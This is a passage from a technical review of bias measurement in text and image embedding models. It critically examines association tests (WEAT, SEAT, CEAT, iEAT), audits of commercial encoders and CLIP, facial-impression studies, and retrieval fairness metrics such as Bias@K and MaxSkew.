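After correction, the only evidence for the double bind came from competence tests with the near-empty templates, which don't mention engineering. This suggests a general association between women and incompetence rather than the double bind. Even that reading is doubtful, because the "incompetent" list includes "gentle" and "passive" and the "competent" list includes "tough" and "bold". An encoder that had learned only that "gentle" is a feminine word would get a positive score.

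### Erratic p-values and empty results

Some results make little sense if the tests measure what they are meant to. One test measures how maths and the arts are associated with male and female terms, and another does the same for science and the arts. The word lists are the same size and the stereotypes are nearly the same, so the p-values should be similar. For the GloVe average, the p-value was 0.00001 on both sentence tests. For BERT, it was 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science. GPT showed the reverse pattern, with 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science.

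The three tests of European and African American names gave even stranger results. Each test uses fewer words than the one before, so the evidence should get weaker, but in the sentence-level tests of ELMo it got stronger, with p-values falling from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that the encoders don't treat each list of names as one coherent concept, so a result for these names may not hold for others. They suggested two causes: the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for these encoders.

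They also warned against reading a null result as a lack of bias. In the flowers and insects test, using single words instead of sentences, $d$ was −0.03 for ELMo, 0.20 for GPT and 0.22 for BERT, none of them significant. It is hard to believe that these models had learned no link between flowers and pleasantness from millions of sentences. A test that misses such a common association can also miss a prejudice.

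The narrow cone described in the previous section is one possible reason. It can distort the test only by affecting some word lists more than others. If it raised every cosine by the same amount, the subtraction in $s(w,A,B)$ would cancel it, and if it shrank every difference equally, $d$ would stay the same. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) checked for such distortion in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* by running the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening, which centres the embeddings and rescales them so that they vary about equally in every direction.

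After whitening, 10 of the 70 results became significant and 12 stopped being significant. GPT-2 had the narrowest cone, with an average cosine of 0.997 between random pairs of embeddings. Before whitening, it appeared to associate weapons rather than musical instruments with pleasantness ($d$ = −0.87), but afterwards the association reversed to the expected direction ($d$ = 1.05). The whitened result is more believable in this case because whitening also raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62.

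Whitening did not always help. In a version of RoBERTa trained contrastively as a sentence encoder, it reduced the instruments and weapons effect from 1.47 to 0.15, removing an association that almost certainly exists in ordinary English. For BERT, all three race results lost significance after whitening, but its match with human ratings of sentence similarity also got slightly worse, so it's unclear which of BERT's race results to trust.

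Another way to check a null result is to test whether the embeddings contain any information about gender. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) trained small classifiers to predict a person's gender from the embedding of their biography. It measured how easily the classifiers learned this at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and Jina's embedding models, and compared the results with those from copies of the models with random weights. Gender was easiest to recover from the final layer, which usually supplies the sentence embedding. BERT's near-zero SEAT scores therefore don't mean that its embeddings lack information about gender. The paper defines bias as recoverable gender, but that is not the same as a stereotype. If a biography refers to someone as "she", an accurate encoder could be expected to keep that information.

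### Sampling natural contexts

SEAT's templates are a tiny and unusual sample of English. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) replaced them with real sentences in the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). Because BERT's embedding of a word depends on the sentence it appears in, one set of words can produce many different effect sizes. Twenty words with two sentences each give $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations.

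For each word, they collected sentences from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. They then picked one sentence at random for every word, took the word's embedding from it, and computed the WEAT effect size. After 10,000 repetitions they combined the effect sizes $d_i$ into a weighted average:

$$d_{\text{combined}}=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2}$$

Here $V_i$ is the estimated variance within sample $i$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between samples. This is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between contexts instead of treating those differences as errors around a single value.

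For European and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, CEAT's combined effect was 0.49 for ELMo, 0.44 for BERT, −0.11 for GPT and −0.19 for GPT-2. When Guo and Caliskan used the same sentences for every model, BERT's effect fell to 0.31 and GPT-2's became positive, at 0.09. BERT's effect in SEAT was only 0.05, but the two tests use different versions of BERT and different embeddings. CEAT uses the embedding of the name itself, while SEAT uses one for the whole sentence, so CEAT can't be applied directly to a commercial encoder that returns only one embedding per text.

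Guo and Caliskan rank GPT-2 as the least biased of the four models. But GPT-2 also had an effect of only 0.14 for flowers and insects, and −0.27 for instruments and weapons. Together with the whitening results, this suggests that CEAT measured GPT-2's associations poorly, and that the model's low race and gender scores are weak evidence of what it learned.

The p-values require even more caution. Most are below $10^{-30}$, and BERT had a significant result with an effect of just 0.02. Researchers choose the number of samples, and the standard error shrinks as that number grows. Five tests that were significant with 10,000 samples were not significant with 1,000, although the effect sizes changed by less than 0.1. Every sample reuses the same few words, so more samples give a more precise estimate of how context affects the result but no evidence about other names. The spread of effects across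 contexts is more informative than the p-value.

CEAT also covered groups defined by both race and gender. In the four main tests of these groups, the largest effect was 1.51, in ELMo, for Mexican American women compared with European American men. In ELMo and BERT, all four tests gave larger effects than the tests of race alone. This may be partly because Guo and Caliskan chose attributes that were strongly associated with these groups in GloVe.

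### Audits of text embedding models

Companies now sell access to encoders that return an embedding for any text. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models, including commercial encoders from OpenAI, Cohere, Amazon, Voyage AI and AI21. It measured whether each of about 60 occupations was closer to "woman" or "man", and to "girl" or "boy".

Most models placed "nurse" and "homemaker" closer to the female words, and "manager" and "captain" closer to the male ones. Other associations varied between models. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and Meta's Llama 2 placed "CEO" closer to the female words, and "sheriff" was one of the most female occupations in a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The BAAI model was built for Chinese, which may explain some of its odd results with English words. The choice of gender words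 also mattered. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" was closer to "girl" than to "boy" but closer to "man" than to "woman".

The differences in cosine similarity ranged from about −0.02 to 0.02 in Voyage AI's model and from −0.2 to 0.5 in msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, an open model for search. Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that some models are much more biased than others, but these differences aren't directly comparable across models.

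The Llama 2 results show another weakness of the method. Every occupation, including "construction worker", was closer to the female words. Llama 2 may associate every job with women, but a simpler explanation is that its embeddings for "woman" and "girl" are closer to most words. WEAT would cancel such an offset by subtracting the scores of a second group of target words. Without that step, the order of occupations within a model is more trustworthy than the sign of any one difference.

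*Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, 2025), a much larger audit, has the same problem. It applies a single-category test, which scores one word at a time against two attribute lists, to 100,000 common English words. In OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 63% of the words were closer to the female list. The figure was 33% for Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, 29% for Google's text-embedding-004 and 14% for Microsoft's E5-large-v2. For BAAI's BGE-M3, the paper gives 46% in a chart and 54% in a table. There is no obvious reason why the unbiased figure should be 50%, since the 100,000 words include many men's and women's names and words for things like clothes and sports.

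Their results on race look more extreme. Between 81% and 96% of the words were closer to the "White" list than to the "Black" list. But ChatGPT wrote the lists, and they consist mostly of nationalities, such as "American", "British" and "Canadian" for White and "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Ethiopian" for Black. Common English words may well be closer to the names of English-speaking countries for reasons that have little to do with race, and the nationalities also differ in how common they are. A comparison of personal names, as in the original WEAT, would be better evidence.

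Other audits focus on encoders for recruitment. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) applied SEAT to MPNet, a general language model, and to a job-matching encoder built from it. Both had significant associations between gender and occupation (p < 0.01). The effect sizes were similar on the standard career and family test, but the job-matching encoder had a larger effect on a test with job titles from engineering and the creative arts. Training an encoder for a specialised task can therefore strengthen a stereotype in the area where people will use it.

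Languages with grammatical gender allow a more direct test, because many job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) compared the rankings that encoders produced for the two forms of each title. The rankings differed for every model tested, and the differences were generally largest in German.

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, rejected WEAT and SEAT as tests for hiring software because their word lists and short templates are too unlike CVs. She used 99,000 real biographies from 28 professions to compare six versions of two multilingual encoders, LaBSE and E5. For each profession, she computed the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a lower average as a sign of more gender bias.

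Yadav first counted every pair of biographies as a separate observation, with up to 290 million pairs in one profession. This analysis gave a p-value near 0 for a difference of only 0.0046 between two models, but the pairs are not independent because each biography appears in thousands of them. She then treated each profession as one observation, which left 28. Under this stricter test, knowledge distillation, a form of further training in which a model learns to copy another model's outputs, still lowered the average cosine in E5-base from 0.776 to 0.599.

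That large drop may not be a change in gender bias. When Yadav centred the embeddings or removed their dominant directions, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. Her measure also has no same-gender pairs for comparison, so a model that moves all biographies further apart will look more biased. She relies partly on a separate test with stereotyped sentences, in which the distilled models preferred the stereotype in some categories.

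Together, these audits cover fairly recent encoders from OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Microsoft, BAAI and Jina, but not equally well. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's Gemini encoder appear only in *What is in a name?* (2025), which tests how strongly personal names affect the similarity of stories rather than whether the embeddings contain stereotypes. *Unified Work Embeddings* compares its encoder with the newer Qwen3-8B on job matching, but its SEAT results cover only MPNet and versions of its own model.

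## Association tests for images and for images with text

The WEAT formulas use only cosines, so they also work on embeddings of pictures. But choosing good pictures is harder than choosing good words, because any photograph of something pleasant, unlike the word "pleasant", has colour and a background, and either can affect its embedding.

### Pictures in place of words

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). It uses the same effect size measure and permutation test as WEAT, but with pictures for both the groups and the attributes. Some of the pictures came from the psychologists' own tests, and many of the others from Google Image Search. A search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself, so Steed and Caliskan searched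 instead for things that people had rated as easy to picture and clearly pleasant or unpleasant, such as a sunset or a morgue.

They tested two encoders trained without captions or labels on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web photographs. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel of an image, and SimCLRv2 learns by matching altered copies of the same photograph. Any stereotype in these encoders must therefore come from what appears together in the pictures, such as men with suits and ties. Some of the effect sizes are below, with an asterisk marking p-values under 0.05.

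| Groups and attributes | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Male/female, career/family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Light/dark skin, pleasant/unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| Thin/fat people, pleasant/unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| White/Black people, tools/weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| European/African Americans, pleasant/unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |

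At least one encoder had a significant effect in the expected direction in 8 of the 15 tests based on human experiments. Steed and Caliskan attribute the null results to small samples, but even six pictures per group allow 924 splits, enough for a very low p-value. In their larger race test, with 40 pictures per group, iGPT's effect changed from −0.62 to 1.16, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which pictures represent each group.

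Brightness may explain part of the skin-tone result. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) links many of the biases in the early layers of vision transformers, a common type of image encoder, to simple features such as pixel brightness, and gives skin tone and weight as examples. iGPT's largest effects in the table were also for skin tone and weight, and it shrinks every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. If the unpleasant pictures are darker on average, an encoder could place darker faces nearer to them without having learned any social bias. SimCLRv2 trains on pictures with randomly distorted colours, which should make it less sensitive to brightness, and it had no significant skin-tone effect.

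The results also depend on which layer the embeddings come from. Those above come from the middle of iGPT, where they work best for recognising objects. Embeddings from the final layer, which predicts pixels, showed very little significant bias, but the model's output still contained stereotypes. Steed and Caliskan gave iGPT ten artificial portraits cropped below the neck and had it draw the rest. In the completions for women, 52.5% had a bikini or low-cut top. In those for men, 7.5% were shirtless or had a low-cut top, and 42.5% had a suit or other work clothes.

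### Encoders that combine a picture with a text

Some encoders take a picture and a text together and produce embeddings that depend on both. ViLBERT and VisualBERT, for example, extend BERT so that the embedding of "lawyer" changes with the picture beside it. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) used this to test whether a picture of a woman working as a lawyer weakens the association between lawyers and men. They collected 10,228 images for their tests, which they called "grounded" because the pictures tie the words to something visible.

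Let $m$ be the embedding of "man" with a picture of a man, and $f$ the embedding of "woman" with a picture of a woman. Let $A_m$ and $A_f$ be embeddings of "lawyer" with pictures of male and female lawyers, and $B_m$ and $B_f$ the same for "teacher". With $s$ as the WEAT score of one item against two attribute sets, the three tests are

$$S_1=s(m,\,A_m\cup A_f,\,B_m\cup B_f)-s(f,\,A_m\cup A_f,\,B_m\cup B_f)$$

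$$S_2=s(m,A_m,B_m)-s(f,A_f,B_f)$$

$$S_3=\tfrac12\Big(\big|s(m,A_m,B_m)-s(m,A_f,B_f)\big|+\big|s(f,A_f,B_f)-s(f,A_m,B_m)\big|\Big)$$

$S_1$ pools all the pictures, so it measures the overall association between gender and occupation. $S_2$ compares "woman" only with pictures of female lawyers and teachers, and "man" only with pictures of male ones. If the pictures could override the stereotype, $S_2$ should be close to zero. $S_3$ measures how much the scores change when the gender of the people in the pictures changes. The full tests add up these scores over several words for each group.

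For gender and occupation, ViLBERT's sentence-level effect size was 1.82 on the first test and 1.81 on the second, so pictures of women in the jobs made almost no difference. On the third test, the effect size was 0.01, and most of the other results were not significant either. Ross and colleagues concluded that the biases come mainly from language.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. With pictures from Conceptual Captions, the collection on which ViLBERT was trained, the third test gave an effect of 1.80 for the same stereotype, which suggests that the pictures mattered a great deal. Some of the published effect sizes for the third test are also negative, as low as −1.74. The test's formula is built from absolute values and can't produce a negative result, so the calculation must have differed from it.

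These results don't apply directly to CLIP. It encodes images and text separately, so a picture of a female lawyer can't change its embedding of the word "lawyer".

### Mixed tests of CLIP

With separate encoders for images and text, a test can take the groups from pictures and the attributes from words, or the reverse. Every cosine in such a test compares a picture with a text, so the modality gap does not skew the result toward one group merely because picture–text cosines are low.

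In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models. The tests used pictures only, texts only, pictures for the groups and texts for the attributes, or the reverse. The pleasant and unpleasant attributes were pictures and words with published human ratings.

About 79% of the 3,406 results went in the direction found in people. That share includes the harmless tests of flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, so it overstates the evidence about social groups. A positive result on the gender test is a bias in favour of women, because the expected direction was based on psychologists' finding that people associate women more than men with pleasant things. The social biases depended heavily on whether pictures or words represented the groups, so a text-only test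 of CLIP is a poor substitute for a test that uses faces.

This survey dates from February 2025 and does not include SigLIP 2, which Google released that month, or the multimodal embedding models of 2026. Its results may not hold for them.

### Scoring one face against two sets of words

The single-category test from the audit of 100,000 English words, in full the single-category embedding association test (SC-EAT), can also score a single face. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, write it as

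$$d(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

Here $w$ is the embedding of the face, and $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of attributes.

Suppose a face has a cosine of 0.24 with "friendly", 0.22 with "honest", 0.21 with "rude" and 0.19 with "cruel". The means are 0.23 for the positive words and 0.20 for the negative ones. The standard deviation of the four cosines is about 0.018, so $d$ is 0.03/0.018, or about 1.66. As with WEAT, a small difference in cosine produces a large effect size.

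If one face's cosines are all 0.02 lower than another's, both faces get the same score, because subtracting the cosines for negative words from those for positive words removes the shift. This is useful if CLIP matches some people's photographs less closely with every caption. But the score has no natural zero. If an encoder places every face nearer to positive words than to negative ones, every face gets a positive score, and only differences between groups are informative.

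Ghate, Charlesworth and their co-authors compared each face with 25 very positive and 25 very negative words, placed in nearly empty sentences such as "This is the word happy." They used 1,000 faces for each of six groups defined by race and gender. The photographs came from a database of 597 people who had reported their own race and gender. The researchers blended photographs of people from the same group to make more faces, so the 1,000 faces in each group are not independent samples.

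### Which words CLIP matches with which faces

An audit can also start from a word and compare its cosine similarity with images of faces from different groups. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* does this with So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories, such as occupation, religion, appearance and crime. Its compilers combined words from earlier lists with about 40% of those suggested by the language model GPT-3.5.

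They turned each word into a caption, such as "a photo of a bossy person", and compared it with the FairFace photographs using four CLIP models. For a caption $c$ and a group $G$, the score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in G}\cos(c,x)-\operatorname{mean}_{x\notin G}\cos(c,x)}{\operatorname{sd}_{x}\cos(c,x)}$$

The standard deviation is calculated across all the faces. In OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on public web data, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern faces, and "oriental" scored 1.14 for East Asian faces. The highest-scoring words about behaviour were "ambitious" for men (0.53) and "bossy" for women (0.60).

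These scores are more informative than the lists of top words, because nearly all the words in some categories are negative, so every group has a negative top word there. The top crime word was "psychopath" for white faces (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino faces (0.20), both far below the score for Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist". For women, the top crime word scored 0.02.

Unlike SC-EAT, this score is affected by how well a group's faces match captions in general. The top political word for Black faces, "populist", scored −0.07, so every political word on the list was closer on average to the faces of other people. This could mean that OpenCLIP associates Black people less with politics, or that their photographs have lower cosines with all captions.

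The auditors also examined the 100 faces closest to each caption. More than half of those for "homemaker" were Indian women, a pattern that separate tests of race and gender could miss. The auditors summarised the results using normalised entropy, which is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. A set of 80 men and 20 women would score 0.72. On this measure, gender bias was greatest for occupations, and racial bias was greatest for religion, politics and education. OpenCLIP had the least racial bias of the four models but the most gender bias. A version of CLIP altered to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias but the most racial bias.

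A smaller test gives much weaker evidence. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) used four CLIP models to compare 220 face photographs, half perceived as male and half as female, with what the abstract describes as 150 statements about work. Each statement's score was its mean cosine similarity with the men's faces minus that with the women's. To estimate the scores expected by chance, they shuffled the gender labels and recalculated. The average size of the real scores was between 1.84 and 2.00 times the average after shuffling.

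That ratio doesn't establish a stereotype, because a general offset like the one in Llama 2's embeddings would also raise it. The published figures have more basic problems:

- Domestic labour is the most male category, at 1.18, and technical labour the most female, at −0.898. Yet the statements listed as most female include "nurse" and "caregiver", and those listed as most male include "engineer" and "mechanic".
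- Five of the six category averages lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals.
- A gap of 1.18 between mean cosines is not credible for CLIP, whose cosines between pictures and texts rarely exceed 0.4. The scores must be on a different scale, which the paper does not explain.
- The breakdown of the texts adds up to 320, not 150.

The individual occupations fit the pattern in other studies, but the category results are not usable.

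### First impressions of faces

People quickly judge strangers' characters from their faces, often wrongly. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested whether 43 CLIP models had learned the same impressions. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness.

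For each attribute, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between a face and a caption such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing", then subtracted the face's similarity to an opposite caption, such as "a photo of someone who is shy". They avoided "not outgoing" because CLIP often ignores negation. They then calculated the rank correlation between these differences and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the faces in the same order.

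To study the effect of training data, they compared 27 of the models, nine for each of three sizes of dataset. The average correlations for some of the attributes were:

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

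Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest dataset. This fits the results for trustworthiness well, but it fits less well for sexuality, where the correlation was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset, and for "smart", where it stopped rising after 400 million pairs. Even for trustworthiness, the correlation varied widely among models trained on the largest dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.18 and a highest value of 0.59.

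The models trained on the least data could already recognise happy faces, but their trustworthiness scores had no positive correlation with people's. The models also had to learn what people infer from a smile. The number of parameters had no detectable effect. The best predictor of how closely the models matched people on an attribute was how much the human raters agreed with one another, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.76 across the 34 attributes. We would expect this if the models learn impressions from captions, because a judgement that most people share should appear more consistently in what they write.

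These correlations measure agreement with human impressions, not accuracy, because the faces are artificial and don't belong to real people who could be trustworthy or not. The correlations also don't measure whether one group gets worse scores than another, which requires comparing faces by race, gender or age.

### Changing one feature of a face at a time

Groups of ordinary photographs can differ in ways other than the trait being studied. If the women in a collection smile more than the men, their photographs may be closer to "friendly" because of the smiles rather than their gender. FairFace's labels don't cover expression or lighting, so an audit that uses the dataset can't easily separate their effects from those of gender.

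In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using artificial faces. Their dataset, CausalFace, starts from 100 invented people. An image generator made six versions of each, one for every combination of three races (Asian, Black and white) and two genders, keeping features such as clothing and background as similar as possible. It then made 30 images of each version, varying age, smile, lighting and pose one at a time, for a total of 18,000 images. Nine human raters per attribute checked that the changes had worked and that the person still looked the same.

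The captions used words from psychological theories of how people judge others, such as words for warmth (good intentions) and competence (the ability to carry them out). Even without such a word, the groups differed. With neutral captions such as "a photo of a person", Asian women had significantly higher cosines than the other groups, and Black men significantly lower ones. They therefore subtracted the neutral cosine. For a face $i$, a caption $t_w$ with the word $w$, and the same caption without it, $t_0$, the score is

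$$\Delta(i,w)=\cos(i,t_w)-\cos(i,t_0)$$

Averaging over several words and captions makes the result less dependent on any one wording.

Subtracting the neutral caption's cosine removes differences in how well faces match captions in general, but it can create new ones. Suppose one face has a cosine of 0.25 with the neutral caption and 0.26 with "a photo of a friendly person", while another has 0.22 and 0.24. The first face is closer to the "friendly" caption, but its score is 0.01 and the second face's is 0.02. If the encoder represents one group as the default kind of person, that group's neutral cosines will be high and all its scores will be lower. Comparing a positive word with a negative one avoids this, because the neutral cosine cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

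Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. The largest differences were between invented people of the same race and gender. Changing a frown to a smile generally made the scores more positive, as it would with human judges. If an audit doesn't account for expression, a difference in smiling could therefore look like a difference between groups, or hide a real bias.

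Black women stood out most, with the lowest competence score of the six groups when smiling least and the highest when smiling most. Their competence score also fell steeply with age. White women's fell less steeply, and men's stayed about the same. It is hard to explain why smiling more raised the score for negative words about sincerity and friendliness for Asian and Black women but lowered it for men.

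Because the experimenters changed one feature at a time, they could attribute a difference in scores to that feature more safely than with ordinary photographs. This works only if the generator changed nothing else, but they found small differences in brightness between the groups, and image encoders can respond to brightness directly. The generator may also reproduce a stereotype of how a Black woman looks and add features that have nothing to do with race. Human raters can catch some of these changes, but CLIP may respond to others that people don't notice. The dataset varies age with only one expression, so it can't show whether a smile affects older and younger women differently. All the results come from a single version of CLIP.

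The age patterns for Black women did not appear when Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on FairFace and UTKFace, another collection of real photographs. They argue that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hide the patterns there. Some of the patterns may instead come from the artificial faces themselves. The artificial and real images had similar average cosines and WEAT scores, but similar averages can hide differences in how the scores change with age. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, describes a method that could help decide between the two explanations. The method edits only the faces in real photographs, so the clothing and background stay the same.

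## Measuring who appears in image search results and zero-shot labels

An association test averages cosine similarities over every face in a collection, but someone searching for images sees only the top-ranked results. Measures of bias in search results therefore count how many people from each group appear in those top results instead.

### Counting the people in a ranked list

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, introduced Bias@K for queries that don't mention gender, such as "a person is cooking". K is the number of results counted. If $N_m$ of the top K pictures show only men and $N_f$ show only women, the score for a query $c$ is

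$$\Delta_K(c)=\frac{N_m-N_f}{N_m+N_f}$$

The score is 0 if there are no such pictures. Bias@K is the average of these scores over all queries.

Suppose half the people in a collection are women, and the top 100 pictures for "a photo of a smart person" show 70 men and 30 women. The score is 0.40, and the positive sign means the list favours men. However, opposite stereotypes cancel when scores are averaged across queries. A search tool that returned only men for "plumber" and only women for "nurse" would average 0.

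Skew compares the list with a desired share for each group. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed it at LinkedIn for searches that rank job candidates. If group $a$ has a share $p_a$ of the top K results and a desired share $q_a$, then

$$\text{Skew}_a@K=\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a},\qquad \text{MaxSkew}@K=\max_a \text{Skew}_a@K$$

In tests of CLIP, Ramos and colleagues set $q_a$ to the group's share of the whole collection. In the example, the skew is ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.51 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.34. If 70% of the people in the collection were men, the same list would have a MaxSkew of 0 but still have a Bias@100 score of 0.40.

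Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, use a variant that takes the largest absolute value:

$$\max_a\left|\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}\right|$$

This gives 0.51 for the example, because the shortfall of women is larger on a logarithmic scale than the surplus of men. Published skews are comparable only if they use the same formula and the same logarithm base. Geyik and colleagues define skew with the natural logarithm, but their worked example gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value, instead of −0.69.

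With the absolute variant, Zhao and colleagues report an average skew of 0.17 for one version of CLIP in the top 100 results from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Chance accounts for part of such a skew. A random list of 100 people from a half-female collection would differ from an even split by about four people on average, which gives an absolute skew of about 0.08.

The number of groups also affects the scale. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, found an average MaxSkew of 0.233 for gender and 0.549 for race in the same CLIP model, and concluded that its racial bias was more than twice its gender bias. But the highest possible MaxSkew is ln 2, or 0.69, for two groups of equal size, and ln 7, or 1.95, for seven. It isn't obvious which bias is worse, because in a single list 0.233 would mean that one gender had 63% of the places instead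 of 50%, and 0.549 would mean that one race had 25% instead of 14%.

Bias@K and MaxSkew both measure bias as stereotyped association, since the query gives no reason to prefer one group. Neither accounts for the order of results within the top K, so a list with all its women at the bottom scores the same as one with the same number of women spread throughout.

### The 2021 audit of gender-neutral queries

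Wang and colleagues tested CLIP on Flickr30K and COCO, another collection of captioned photographs. They made the captions gender-neutral, for example changing "a man with a red helmet" to "a person with a red helmet", and used them as search queries. They took the gender labels from the original captions, counting a picture as male if at least one of its captions had a masculine word and none had a feminine one.

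CLIP's Bias@10 was 0.26 on a COCO test with 1,000 images and 0.36 on Flickr30K. The formula leaves out pictures with no gender label, so these scores mean that about 63% and 68% of the labelled pictures were male. Later papers often misreport the COCO result as 6.4 men in the top ten, when it is 6.3 in every ten labelled pictures. For "a person is cooking", only two of the top ten pictures showed women.

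Much of the imbalance toward men could come from the photographs available rather than from CLIP itself. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) cites labels for COCO in which 47.4% of the people are men and 23.7% are women. A random choice of people in those proportions would give a Bias@10 of about 0.33, higher than CLIP's score. The comparison is rough, because queries that return no people count as 0 and lower CLIP's average.

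A second test by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem, because having more pictures of one gender does not by itself create a gap in the score. They took pictures for 100 occupations from Google Image Search, with gender labels from crowd workers. For each occupation, they compared its average cosine similarity to pictures of men with its average for pictures of women. The average absolute difference was 0.011.

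Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, studied searches of COCO with CLIP models and BLIP-2, a later model that also learned to write captions. They attribute unfair results to both the encoders and the unequal numbers of people from each group in the collection. They also object that people don't search only with neutral queries. A search for "a woman driving" should not return equal numbers of men and women, and a fair search tool should find the right pictures equally well for every group.

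### Comparing recall between groups

Ramos and colleagues measure this second kind of fairness with the divergence between groups' recall. They take each group's top-five recall, $r_a$, divide it by the total for all groups, and compare the results with equal shares. For $n$ groups,

$$p_a=\frac{r_a}{\sum_b r_b},\qquad D=\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{1/n}$$

This captures bias as unequal performance. $D$ is 0 when recall is the same for every group.

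If recall is 90% for lighter-skinned people and 75% for darker-skinned people, the shares are 0.545 and 0.455, and $D$ is only 0.004. Even if one group's recall were half the other's, $D$ would be only 0.057, so a small value can correspond to a large gap. Recalls of 60% and 50% would also give 0.004, because $D$ depends only on the ratio between the recalls. Nor does $D$ show which group has the lower recall. Publishing each group's recall alongside $D$ would solve these problems.

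### What the test collections contain

MaxSkew tests often use the faces in FairFace. To stop white faces from dominating, Kärkkäinen and Joo adjusted how many Flickr photographs they took from each country, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. This made the seven race groups similar in size but did not balance everything else. When *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) merged FairFace's nine age groups into five, the number of faces was uneven across race and age. A measured difference between races could therefore partly come from differences in age or in the kinds of photographs people post in different countries.

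The choice of face dataset can affect a bias score more than the choice of model. Berg and colleagues found a gender MaxSkew of 0.233 on FairFace but only 0.034 on UTKFace with the same CLIP model, while four versions of CLIP scored between 0.185 and 0.233 on FairFace. They still describe MaxSkew as consistent across datasets and prefer it to WEAT, whose sign changed with the dataset and with small changes in wording. They also praise FairFace for protecting privacy, mistakenly describing its photographs of real people as computer-generated.

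PHASE, by Garcia and colleagues, has whole scenes with captions, so it can test recall. It covers 35,347 people in 18,889 web images from Google's Conceptual Captions collection. Three crowd workers labelled each person's perceived age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity from a cropped picture, then judged emotion and activity from the full image. Agreement between workers on Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Cohen's, was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for skin tone in six categories. Agreement on skin tone rose to 0.59 with just two categories, lighter and darker.

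PHASE keeps the demographic imbalance of the web, with men making up 63.6% of the people and white people 62.5%. The labels "man" and "White" occur together 13,651 times, but "woman" and "Black" only 823 times, so estimates for Black women are much less precise than those for white men. Activities also differ by gender. Workers labelled 26.9% of the men but 5.1% of the women as doing sport, and 21% of the men but 42.8% of the women as posing. If captions of sport are easier to match than captions of people posing, recall will differ by gender even when the encoder handles men and women in the same activity alike.

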